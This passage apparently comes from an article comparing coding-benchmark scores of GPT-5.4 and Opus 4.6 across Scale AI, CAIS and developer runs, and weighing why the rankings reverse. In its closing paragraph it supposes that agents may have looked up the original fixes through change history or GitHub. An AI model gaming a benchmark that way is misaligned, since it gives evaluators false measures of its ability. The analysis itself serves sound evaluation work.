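|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 51.9% | 59.1% | GPT-5.4 by 7.2 points |
| CAIS | 56.7% | 50.5% | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 points |
| Each model's developer | 53.4% | 57.7% | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 points |

Scale AI and CAIS used the same 731 tasks, ran GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort and gave both models a command-line scaffold. Chance alone cannot explain a reversal this large. GPT-5.4's score rose to 54.7% when CAIS ran it with OpenAI's Codex, but was still two points below Opus 4.6's.

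One possible cause is access to the original fixes. CAIS hid each project's change history and blocked GitHub so that agents couldn't look them up. Morph notes that the maintainers of mini-SWE-agent closed a similar loophole in March 2026, but Scale AI's leaderboard doesn't date its runs, so they may predate that change. If GPT-5.4 had looked up more fixes than Opus 4.6, closing the loophole would have lowered its score more. Another possible cause is the difference in limits, since CAIS stopped agents after 100 minutes and Scale AI after 250 turns. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both models with both scaffolds, under the same limits and with the history removed.
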